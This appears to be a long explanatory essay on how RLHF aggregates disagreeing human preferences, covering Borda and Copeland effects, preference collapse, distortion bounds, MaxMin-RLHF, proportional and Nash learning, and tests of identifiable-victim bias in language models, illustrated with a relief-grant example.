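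One advantage of ignoring intensity is that a small group of fanatics can't win by caring more than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But this is a reason to distrust only some strong preferences, and the comparisons don't distinguish a fanatic from a hungry person.

### One score for everyone

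To fit the scores in the Bradley–Terry model, developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the recorded choices. Each comparison adds

ln(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser)))

to the loss, where r is a response's score. The loss is small when the winner scores much higher than the loser and large when it scores much lower.

If a share p of people pick L, and L scores d points more than S, the average loss is

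p × ln(1 + e^−d) + (1 − p) × ln(1 + e^d).

The loss is smallest when 1/(1 + e^−d) = p, where d is the gap between the two options' scores and p is the share of people who picked L. At that point, the model predicts exactly that share. Solving for d gives ln(p/(1 − p)). If a million people pick L and 400,000 pick the other option, the gap is ln 2.5, or about 0.92.

With more than two responses, one set of scores often can't match every head-to-head result. The fit then ranks responses by the Borda rule. A response's Borda score, B(y), is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, independently of the others. The proof is short:

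1. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) reduces the loss. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the model's average predicted win rate for y must equal its actual average win rate. B(y) is therefore the average, over random alternatives z, of 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).
2. Let f(t) be the average of 1/(1 + e^−(t − r(z))) over the same alternatives. This function rises with t and is the same whichever response we are scoring.
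3. Since B(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, long before anyone trained a chatbot.

The Borda rule rewards broad acceptability. Suppose a third programme, M, would give half a unit to each person in the large groups and 2.5 units to each person in the small communities. People in the large groups rank the programmes L, M, S, and people in the small communities rank them M, S, L. L gets 71% of the vote against each of the others, so its average is 71%. M gets 29% against L and 100% against S, an average of 64%, so L wins.

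Now suppose the evaluators also see a second response that recommends S in slightly different words. They are evenly divided between the two wordings.

| Response | Average win rate with one wording of S | Average win rate with two wordings of S |
|---|---|---|
| L | 71% | 71% |
| M | 64% | 76% |
| S | 14% | 26% |

M now wins, although 71% of people still rank L first. Everyone ranks M first or second, and each extra wording of S adds another answer that M easily beats. This helps the small communities here, and M also has the largest total welfare, at 1.5 million units. But the winner changed because S was paraphrased. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models naturally produce many near-duplicates, so the scores can depend on how often each answer appears in the sample. This resembles partition dependence, with duplicate answers in place of divided groups.

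The Borda rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in the large groups ranked M last, its average would fall to 29% and L would win again.

### Taking the majority's answer first

When several people label the same pair of responses, developers can keep only the majority's answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems do this deliberately, treating disagreement as noise. Fitting scores to majority labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. L beats M and every wording of S, so Copeland ranks L first no matter how many paraphrases the evaluators see, even when Borda would select the compromise.

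Majority labels don't record how many people disagreed. A vote of 71 to 29 produces the same label as 51 to 49 or 100 to 0. If L and S were the only responses, the best-fitting gap between their scores would be infinite, and developers would have to penalise large scores to keep it finite.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider the Copeland rule an improvement. If one response beats every other by a majority, the rule always ranks it first, which Borda doesn't guarantee. They also note that usually only one person labels each comparison. A person from a small community who gets a pair then decides its label. Minority preferences can therefore survive in this data, but they can disappear when developers pay for several labels per pair and keep only the majority label.

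### Reversing a unanimous preference

In practice, reward models have to score responses nobody has compared, so they learn general patterns and can't score each response independently. Changing the score of one response changes the scores of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can rank one response above another even when every evaluator prefers the other.

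Their proof uses six options and a model that multiplies each of two features by a weight and adds the results. Here is a version with relief proposals, whose reach and speed we measure relative to proposal C:

| Proposal | Reach | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 71% of evaluators like both wide reach and speed, and value a unit of speed four times as much as a unit of reach. They rank the proposals A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, from best to worst. The other 29% want the money to go to fewer people and don't care about speed, so they rank the proposals C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. Everyone prefers C′ to C, the majority because it is faster and the minority because it reaches fewer people.

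The Bradley–Terry fit gives reach a weight of about 0.58 and speed a weight of about 0.08. C′ therefore scores about −0.05, below C's score of zero. The fit attributes most of the majority's choices to reach, because reach explains why they prefer A to B and both to C. The fitted weights don't describe either group's preferences.

Even when all evaluators agree on a comparison, the trained scores may not match it. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with a large family of loss functions, not just the Bradley–Terry one. However, they show only that such cases exist, and their model holds the features fixed, whereas developers often train the features too. Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to richer models. Perfect agreement is rare among real evaluators, so the result matters mainly as a limit on what the training method guarantees.

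### Small samples

A reward model might do better if it could tell groups apart, for example by the language of the prompt. It would then need enough data from each group. Suppose 80% of the speakers of one language prefer S, and developers have 20 comparisons from them, 16 of which favour S. To avoid learning from flukes, statistical methods often pull an estimate based on little data towards the overall average. If the pull counts for as much as 40 extra comparisons split like the whole population, the estimated support for S among these speakers is

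(16 + 11.4) / (20 + 40) = 46%.

The model would now give them the majority's answer. With 2,000 comparisons, the estimate would be 79%. Pulling estimates towards the average can reduce the overall error across groups, but estimates for a small group with unusual preferences tend to err towards the majority.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) make a related point in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. A guarantee about average welfare across a population doesn't extend to the groups within it. When they do derive a guarantee for each group, its main error term shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so for a group with 1% of the evaluators it is about ten times as large as for the whole population. They also ran tests using people's ratings of four coffees. After training for the whole population, the best single mix of coffees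 for the worst-served group would on average have given it 28% more welfare than it got. (A method designed to serve every group at once reduced this to 8%.)

### How optimisation enlarges a majority

As the first section showed, the last step can nearly silence the minority even if the scores reflect everyone's choices perfectly. The less developers penalise drift from the original model, the higher the tilt strength β in the formula given there. Since the gap between L and S is ln 2.5, training multiplies the odds of recommending L by 2.5^β:

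| Tilt strength β | Chance of L if the original model was evenly divided | Chance of L if the original model gave L 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 22% |
| 2 | 86% | 41% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% |

If the original model was evenly divided, the adviser's chance of recommending L matches the evaluators' 71% only when β is exactly 1. With the same scores and β, an adviser whose original model recommended L 10% of the time would recommend it only 22% of the time.

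In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) find that without a penalty for drifting from the original model, a 51–49 split in preferences is enough to make a model give the majority's answer every time, which they call preference collapse. With the penalty, the original model's biases carry over even if the reward model is perfect. They cite an earlier finding that language models often put more than 99% probability on the dominant opinion in a population.

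It isn't obvious that the adviser should match the 71–29 split for a single grant, because the fund can pay for only one programme and recommending S 29% of the time would amount to a lottery. Permanent minorities have a stronger complaint. If the evaluators divided the same way on 1,000 similar choices, the small communities would get their preferred answer about 286 times at β = 1 and about ten times at β = 5.

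### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average welfare people can lose when a system learns from comparisons. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case value of

best achievable average utility / average utility under the trained system.

A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half of what they could have had.

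Their main bounds rest on these assumptions:

- Each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1.
- Each person prefers response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^−η(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that person's own utility. The number η is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people pick what is better for them.
- The evaluators are a random sample of the people whose utility counts, and the number of comparisons grows without limit.

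(The paper writes β for η, but it is unrelated to the tilt strength.) Now let

D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η).

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(η) when there are many possible responses. Standard reward learning without a penalty for drift has a distortion of at most D(η)², and for large η its worst case is at least about η. If developers limit how far the model can drift, the worst case can grow exponentially with η, or even be unbounded, depending on how they choose the pairs that people compare. Nash learning from human feedback has a distortion of exactly D(η) with or without a limit on drift.

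At η = 1, the best possible guarantee is about 1.08 and the upper limit for unpenalised reward learning is about 1.17. At η = 5, they are about 2.5 and 6.4. The losses grow as people choose more reliably because, when people nearly always pick the option they like better, even if only by a little, their choices give almost no information about how much more they like it.

The proof of the lower bound uses a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose η is 5 and there are many possible responses. One response, A, gives 20% of people a utility of 1 and everyone else nothing. Every other response gives the remaining 80% a utility of 0.1 and the minority nothing. A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other response, so the data give no reason to choose it over the others. Yet its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

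A small group can also win at everyone else's expense. Gölz and colleagues use a case of this kind to show how a limit on drift can make distortion exponential. Suppose η is still 5, and there are three responses with these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the comparisons are between C and either A or B. The 3% almost always choose B over C, so B beats C 3.6% of the time, while A beats C only 3.2% of the time. B therefore scores higher than A, even though its average utility is 0.03 and A's is 0.19. If the original model almost never gives C, and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to, strong training will make it give B.

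These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. But the sampling assumption is optimistic. If the people who supply the comparisons aren't the people the decision affects, as in the relief case, even a distortion of 1 would mean only that the evaluators got what they wanted.

### Training on different groups' feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper at the AAAI-26 conference, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the choice of evaluators makes a measurable difference to real models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and collected 27,375 ratings. Each person rated five responses to prompts related to gender, from 1 to 5, on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. When several people rated the same response, they disagreed in about 85% of cases.

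The researchers then trained seven language models on the ratings of one group at a time, with the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the results. All three differences were statistically significant:

| Groups compared | Measure | First group's models minus second's |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
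| White and Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female and male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Compared with no training, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, keeping only the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158, and using only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. Keeping every rating also left more data to train on, which might explain part of its advantage but not all of it, because averaging the ratings into one per response still reduced toxicity by 0.229. A five-point scale also reduced toxicity more than a yes-or-no format did (0.242 versus 0.198), which fits the worry that yes-or-no answers discard information about intensity.

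Ali and colleagues gave the groups in each pair equal weight, so their experiment tests the effect of who gives the ratings but not the effect of group size. It can't show how much influence a group with 3% of the ratings would keep in a pooled model. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so a model trained on liberal feedback doesn't represent one shared liberal view. The sample came from only two countries and had too few conservatives and older adults. GPT-4o-mini, the toxicity judge, agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but any single judge applies one standard, and the participants' ratings show that people disagree about what counts as toxic. A lower toxicity score therefore doesn't establish that the training served the minority of raters better.

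## Training methods that weight groups deliberately

Pooling feedback gives each group whatever weight results from the sample, the scores and the final training. Several research teams have designed methods that set the weights deliberately. Each method needs different information about the evaluators, and the resulting recommendations range from always funding Programme L to never funding it.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a trained adviser is in effect a lottery. If it recommends L with probability p, the expected gain is p units for each person in the large groups and 2(1 − p) units for each person in the small communities. Over many similar grants, p is roughly the share that goes to programmes like L.

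### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose fitting a separate reward model for each group of evaluators, then training the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. If r₁ is the average score that the first group's reward model gives to the adviser's answers, r₂ the second group's, and so on for k groups, the best adviser is the one with the largest

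min(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ),

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

Developers don't need to know who belongs to which group, but they need several comparisons from each person and must decide how many groups to look for. They start with a rough reward model for each group and repeat two steps:

1. Assign each evaluator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
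2. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own evaluators.

Once the assignments stop changing, the final training begins. In each round, developers find the group with the lowest average score and adjust the language model in its favour.

If the scores matched the gains in the relief example, this method would maximise the smaller of p and 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p is two thirds, so the adviser would recommend L two thirds of the time, and everyone would have an expected gain of two thirds of a unit.

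Separate reward models can also recover information about stakes that pooling loses. Suppose again that people choose less reliably when little is at stake. If people in the large groups pick L 73% of the time and people in the small communities pick S 88% of the time, the gaps in their reward models are 1 and 2 respectively, which match the true gains. But if people always pick their own programme, the best-fitting gap is infinite for both groups, and the stakes can't be recovered.

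In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated evaluators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. GPT-2, a small early language model, learned to write positive but long reviews when trained with a single reward model. When trained with MaxMin-RLHF, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the test doesn't show what happens when one group can gain only at another's expense.

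For a larger test, GPT-4 played evaluators from two groups with different tastes. When one group had ten times as many evaluators as the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained a larger language model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. These are the win rates for one of three datasets:

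| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, ten-to-one mix | 55% | 45% |
| Single reward model, equal mix | 56% | 52% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60% |

The MaxMin reward models learned from 30 evaluators in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the equal mix. On the other two datasets, MaxMin-RLHF beat the equal mix by only two or three points for the second group. Much of its lead over the skewed mixes therefore seems to come from balanced data.

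Splitting a group whose members all agree doesn't change the minimum, so MaxMin-RLHF avoids the partition dependence that affects square-root weights. The number of groups still matters when people disagree. If developers look for two groups, 3% of evaluators with unusual preferences will probably be placed in a larger group, and their dissatisfaction won't affect the minimum. If developers look for fifty, a few people whom nothing satisfies could hold back everyone else, much as the shepherd did under maximin.

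### Small groups with little data

A group's data limits how good its reward model can be. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with smaller and smaller minorities. MaxMin-RLHF served the two groups about equally well only when the minority's share was at least about 20%, and its reviews suited the minority less and less as the share fell. The method gave the minority's reward model full weight, but that model had become bad at predicting what the minority wanted.

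Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to learn from everyone which features people care about, and from each group how much it cares about each one. Suppose all evaluators judge relief proposals by speed, reach and the recipients' need. The system can learn to recognise these features from the whole dataset, and then needs the minority's few comparisons only to learn how the minority weighs them. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the error shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset, whereas under MaxMin-RLHF it shrinks with the square root of the size of the group's own data. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, their method improved on MaxMin-RLHF's win rate by up to 20%.

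The guarantee may be optimistic for very small groups, because three comparisons give little evidence of how a group weighs anything. The method also relies on groups caring about the same things. If only one minority objects to wells near burial grounds, features learned mostly from other people may leave burial grounds out.

Groups can sometimes have separate models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, sort users into a few clusters and train a policy for each. Each user's feedback also counts slightly in the other clusters, so that a small cluster doesn't depend on a few noisy labels. They tested this on simulated walking robots. The method would suit walking aids better than relief grants, because each person can have their own gait but the fund can pay for only one programme.

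### The zero point of a learned reward

MaxMin-RLHF compares scores between groups, but people's choices don't reveal the zero point of each group's scores, which is also a problem for Nash welfare. If one group's scores all happen to be 20 points higher, that group will seem well served whatever the adviser does.

Suppose developers know the gaps exactly, one unit for people in the large groups and two for people in the small communities. They must still decide what counts as zero:

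| Zero for each person | Score in the large groups | Score in the small communities | Best chance of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting neither programme | p | 2 − 2p | 67% |
| A coin toss between L and S | p − 0.5 | 1 − 2p | 50% |
| Getting the programme they prefer | p − 1 | −2p | 33% |
| A life with no welfare at all | 9 + p | 6 − 2p | 0% |

Every row fits the evaluators' choices equally well, but the rows differ morally. Measuring from a baseline of neither programme equalises what people receive, while measuring from their preferred programme equalises what they miss. Only the last row measures how well people's lives go overall, which is what maximin as an ethical theory is about. On that row the small communities are worse off whatever the adviser does, so maximin selects S outright. Developers can't get this row from comparisons alone, because choices between L and S don't show that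 one person starts at 4 and another at 9.

Maximin over gains also has the odd consequence that the more people in the small communities stand to gain from S, the less often the adviser recommends it, because a smaller chance of S is enough to equalize the expected gains. If S gave each of these people five units instead of two, the expected gains would be equal at p = 5/6, so the adviser would recommend L 83% of the time, up from 67%.

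Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons don't determine the constant that can be added to each group's scores. They set these constants by assuming that every score is a weighted sum of known features, so an answer with zero on every feature scores zero with every group. This makes the arithmetic well defined, but the features usually come from the last layer of a language model, and nobody chose their zero as a point at which two groups are equally well off. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, in their framework, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most widely. Such a group might be badly off or nearly indifferent between answers.

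### Proportional alignment

Developers can avoid comparing scores between groups by giving each opinion its share of the answers. The simplest version draws one evaluator at random and follows that person's first choice, a rule that social choice theorists call random dictatorship. The adviser would then recommend L about 71% of the time and S about 29%.

Each group's share of the population is hard to find when each person has compared only a few pairs of options. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an upper limit on these shares. Everyone who ranks an option first prefers it to every other option, so the share of people who rank it first can't exceed its lowest level of support in any head-to-head comparison. The paper's method recommends each option with a probability proportional to that lowest level, and needs no group labels.

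With only L and S, the worst results are 71% and 29%, and the method matches the shares exactly. It still matches them if we add the compromise programme M, which the large groups rank second and the small communities rank first. The worst results are then 71% for L, 29% for M and zero for S, which equal their shares of first places.

The match isn't always this close. Kim and colleagues show that populations with different first choices can produce identical comparisons. With n options, no method can guarantee every option more than 2/n of its proportional chance, which is 10% for 20 options.

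Paraphrases can change the result here too. If S has two equally popular wordings, each wording's worst result is 29%. Together with L's 71%, the results add up to 129%, and dividing by this total lowers L's chance to 56%. With ten wordings of S, L's chance falls to 20%, although 71% of evaluators still prefer L. To prevent this, developers would have to group the paraphrases together first.

The method limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. Lying can't raise the probability of the group's favourite option above the midpoint between the group's share of evaluators and 100%. For a group with 29% of evaluators, that limit is about 64%. If there are only two options, lying doesn't help the group at all.

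Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. For each group, they divided the probability of choosing its favourite film by the group's share of the population, and they used the lowest result as the measure of proportionality. Ordinary reward learning and Nash learning both scored zero because they never chose some groups' favourites. The proportional method scored 0.49, but its choices beat a randomly chosen film only 60% of the time, compared with 77–78% for the other two methods. The gains were smaller for a language model. On one set of prompts, where simulated evaluators differed in the expertise they wanted from answers, the method scored 0.143 for proportionality, compared with 0.132 for a standard training method.

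Some loss of popularity is unavoidable, because no rule can guarantee each group a fixed fraction of its share and also always choose an option that beats every other. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that moves gradually from proportional choice towards the majority's choice. The right setting depends on the question. If 3% of evaluators believe a false answer about a vaccine, an adviser shouldn't give that answer 3% of the time. For a long series of relief grants that divide the same two populations, proportional choice is attractive because the small communities would regularly get their preferred programme. But it ignores stakes, so it would fund them no more often if S were worth five units to each of them.

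### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback uses people's preferences between pairs of answers without turning them into scores. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, training is a game between two models. Each produces an answer to the same prompt, and a model of human preferences gives the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. Developers look for a model that no rival can beat more than half the time.

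For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If a share q of people prefer A to B, A's margin over B is q − (1 − q). A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every option is at least zero. L's margin over S is 71% − 29%, or about 42 points given rounding, so a maximal lottery selects L every time, as it would even with a 51–49 split.

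The lottery matters when majorities form a cycle. Suppose evaluators rank three kinds of aid as follows:

| Share of evaluators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Food | Water | Clinics |
| 35% | Water | Clinics | Food |
| 25% | Clinics | Food | Water |

Food beats water 65–35, water beats clinics 75–25, and clinics beat food 60–40, so every option loses to another. The maximal lottery gives food a 50% chance, clinics 30% and water 20%, and no option beats this mixture on average. These chances don't match the shares of first choices, since more people rank water first than clinics but water gets a smaller chance. Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however similar they are.

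The best argument for Nash learning is that no method can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per person. But the losses can still be large. Suppose S gives each person in the small communities five units, and people choose with the probabilities used earlier. L still gets about 52% of all choices, so Nash learning always recommends it. The total gain is then one million units, when S would give two million. The distortion is 2, within the guarantee of about 2.5 for people who choose this reliably.

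With the original gains, the lotteries have these expected results:

| Method | Chance of L | Gain per person, large groups | Gain per person, small communities | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Proportional choice | 71% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 943,000 |
| Maximin over gains | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 933,000 |
| Maximin over final welfare | 0% | 0 | 2 | 800,000 |

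### Asking each person twice

Developers who want to protect minorities may lack the data to do so. Halpern and colleagues report results from two teams on what can be learned when each evaluator makes only one comparison. Suppose half the evaluators choose A and half choose B. Everyone might be nearly indifferent and choosing at random, or half might strongly want A and half strongly want B. An egalitarian rule could treat these populations very differently, but both produce the same data, and collecting more single comparisons wouldn't distinguish them.

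Asking each person a second question can distinguish the two cases. Suppose everyone answers two similar questions about whether to help more people or worse-off people. If people choose at random, about half will favour the same side both times, whereas nearly everyone will if they hold firm and opposite views. The answers to each question split 50–50 in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which answers came from the same person.

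Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences in the population under certain conditions, mainly that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answers. Developers can then optimise whichever welfare function they choose. Real preferences may not fit this model well. Many evaluators already label more than one pair, so developers can often get most of the benefit by recording who made each choice. Asking people to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide, can also reveal more about their preferences than a single choice between two.

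### Deciding whom to ask

Developers can save money by having a language model guess how each person would answer and paying for real answers to only some questions. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats accurate representation as a scarce good to distribute among people.

They measure how accurately the training data represent a person by U, which is 1 minus the average squared error in that person's labels. A real answer has no error. The best set of questions is the one with the largest weighted sum of a function of U, and this function can give extra weight to people with a low U, as the priority view does for people with low welfare. The value of asking one more question is then approximately

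expected reduction in error × person's weight × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1).

The constant ε is a small positive number, and a lower ρ gives more priority to people the data represent badly. In one of the main tests, ε was 0.5 and ρ was −5, so an answer from someone with a U of 0.6 counted about four times as much as an equally informative answer from someone with a U of 0.9. Its value doubled again if the person belonged to a group the developers had chosen to favour.

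Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the plain average of U can leave a group badly represented even when the budget could meet every group's minimum requirement. Whenever the budget can meet these requirements, some choice of group weights leads to an allocation that meets them. They also prove that choosing the most valuable question at each step gives the best total, as long as the estimates stay fixed. In experiments on four collections of simulated people, real labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between training on guesses alone and training on true labels.

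The "true" labels in those experiments were synthetic, so the results still need testing on people. The method also estimates errors using other language models. If those models are all wrong about a minority in the same way, the estimates will show little need to ask its members anything. Good representation in the data also doesn't make a group well off, since the adviser could predict a hungry village's choices perfectly and still never fund it.

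### Measuring effects on each person

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose judging a model by what its decisions do for each person. They describe every option by a list of features and compare the model with a coin toss. For a choice between A and B, the model's impact is

(features of A − features of B) × (probability of choosing A − ½).

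Averaging this over all the choices the model will face gives a list of numbers called the impact vector. To find how much the model benefits someone, developers multiply each number by the weight that person gives to the corresponding feature and add the results.

In the relief example, suppose the two features are the gains to each person in the large groups and in the small communities, and that people care only about their own gain. L minus S is then (1, −2). An adviser that always recommends L has an impact of (0.5, −1), so people in the large groups get half a unit more than they would expect from a coin toss, and people in the small communities get one unit less.

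Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and that each impact inside it corresponds to exactly one setting of the parameters that affect these choices. Maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare therefore becomes a linear problem, which is much easier to analyse than one stated in the model's parameters. Designers can also limit harm. For example, L's chance can't exceed 75% if nobody in the small communities may lose more than half a unit compared with the coin toss, and it must be exactly 50% if nobody may lose anything, as in the second row of the table of zero points.

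They also identify rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One is random dictatorship, and another holds a separate vote on each decision and ignores how strongly people feel, which removes any reason to exaggerate. They illustrate the welfare effects of different rules with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

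All this requires a good estimate of each person's preferences, and designers must still choose how much weight each person gets. The coin toss is also a questionable baseline for a relief fund, because it treats a 50% chance of S as something the small communities already have.

### Affected people who give no feedback

Suppose the relief adviser's evaluators are 1,000 taxpayers in a donor country, of whom 600 prefer L and 400 prefer S. Proportional choice now gives L 60%, Nash learning gives it 100%, and MaxMin-RLHF protects whichever group of taxpayers the adviser serves worst. If the gain from S rose from two units to five, these results would change only if the taxpayers changed their minds. Asking the taxpayers more questions would show their views more accurately but add no information about hunger in the small communities.

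Developers could recruit evaluators from the communities or appoint people to speak for them. They could also estimate the recipients' welfare from surveys of food, health and income, and put those estimates directly into the objective. The estimates would supply the starting levels of 4 and 9 that comparisons leave out, so this method suits the relief fund best. But someone would have to decide how to weigh a month's food against a year's schooling, and the adviser would no longer be learning all its values from feedback.

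## Whether language models inherit scope neglect and salience bias

A language model learns a good deal about what people value while it is trained to predict text, before any evaluator compares its answers. That text includes charity appeals, news reports and arguments about how to help the most people. If people write more often and more warmly about one hungry boy than about 400,000 hungry people, the model could learn to favour the boy. Developers also use language models to compare responses or guess how people would answer, so this bias could enter the training data even if no human evaluator shared it.

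Suppose the relief adviser recommends helping the boy in the newspaper photograph instead of a larger group. It may have inherited this preference from human writing. The wording of the request may also have produced the recommendation, in which case rewording the request without changing the choice could reverse it. Or the adviser may have a good reason, such as evidence that the money is more likely to reach the boy. We can't tell from a single recommendation which explanation is right, so the most useful experiments change one thing at a time.

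### One child or millions

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran versions of the experiment with Rokia on 16 language models, with ten experiments and 51,955 usable trials in total. In the basic experiment, a model reads that it has earned $5 for a survey and can give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. It then reads either about one hungry child or about food shortages affecting millions.

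The models gave an average of $4.06 for the child and $3.79 for the statistical victims. Raiyan expresses the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, and gets 0.223. This is about twice the average in the human studies that Lee and Feeley pooled, but only about a quarter of the difference in the original experiment with Rokia. The average also hides large differences between models:

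| Model | One child | Statistics | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

The two versions of Llama 3 are the most relevant to whether language models inherit the bias. The base model has only learned to predict text, while the instruction-tuned one was also trained to follow instructions and give answers people like. Raiyan argues that training on human feedback amplifies the bias, because d is almost three times as large in the tuned model.

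But in dollars, the gap grew only from 86 cents to 99 cents. Most of the rise in d comes from the tuned model's answers varying less, which shrinks the standard deviation. The $5 limit may hide part of a larger increase, because the tuned model gave the child the maximum every time. Raiyan acknowledges that base and tuned models can differ in other ways, such as the mix of data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. The base model already favoured the child, which fits the idea that the preference comes from human text.

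This is a preprint by a single author, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. An appendix divides the same 3,726 trials by temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The average gift for the child is $3.62 at temperature 0 and $3.52 at 0.7, so the two groups combined could not average $4.06. The pooled d is 0.243 at temperature 0 but only 0.096 at 0.7, the setting used in most of the trials.

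Two models reversed direction when the temperature changed. GPT-5.2 favoured the child at temperature 0 (d = 0.44) and the statistical victims at 0.7 (d = −1.57), while GPT-OSS-120B did the opposite. It would be odd to treat either pattern as the model's stable preference about identified victims. The large number of trials doesn't help much, since thousands of repeated answers from 16 models are closer to a sample of 16 than to a sample of thousands.

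### Prompts meant to reduce the bias

Raiyan also tested whether instructions about how to reason would change the gap:

| Instruction before answering | One child | Statistics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 |
| Think about how the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 |

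The step-by-step instruction more than doubled the gap, and d rose from 0.15 to 0.41. This is surprising because the instruction told models to consider how many people the money could help and how to use it most effectively. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more likely, but hasn't yet checked this against the models' written reasoning. The child's story may also give the models more to reason about. They read that the gift will change her life and that she will get food, schooling and medical care, while the statistics include only the number of hungry people. A model looking for the most effective use of $5 could reasonably find the story more convincing.

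The last instruction, which Raiyan calls utilitarian, removed the gap by increasing gifts to the statistical victims. Raiyan therefore recommends that developers of allocation systems tell models to reason about impact per dollar and the number of people helped.

But besides cancelling the effect of a touching story, this instruction commits the model to maximising total welfare, and so to the sum rather than the priority view or partial aggregation. A relief adviser that followed it would choose Programme L over Programme S even if the fund's staff thought the worse-off communities should come first. It would also leave Jones in the transmitter room if enough people were watching the match. A designer who only wants the adviser to ignore photographs needs a narrower instruction, such as to disregard names and personal details unless they affect how much someone would gain.

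A short lesson on the identifiable victim effect widened the gap between the models' gifts to the child and to the statistical victims from 36 to 54 cents. Gifts to the child stayed the same, while gifts to the statistical victims fell by about 18 cents. Raiyan compares this with the human result, but people had responded to the lesson by giving less to Rokia. When asked, the models described the effect correctly in about 94% of cases, so knowing about a bias doesn't seem to be enough for a model to correct it.

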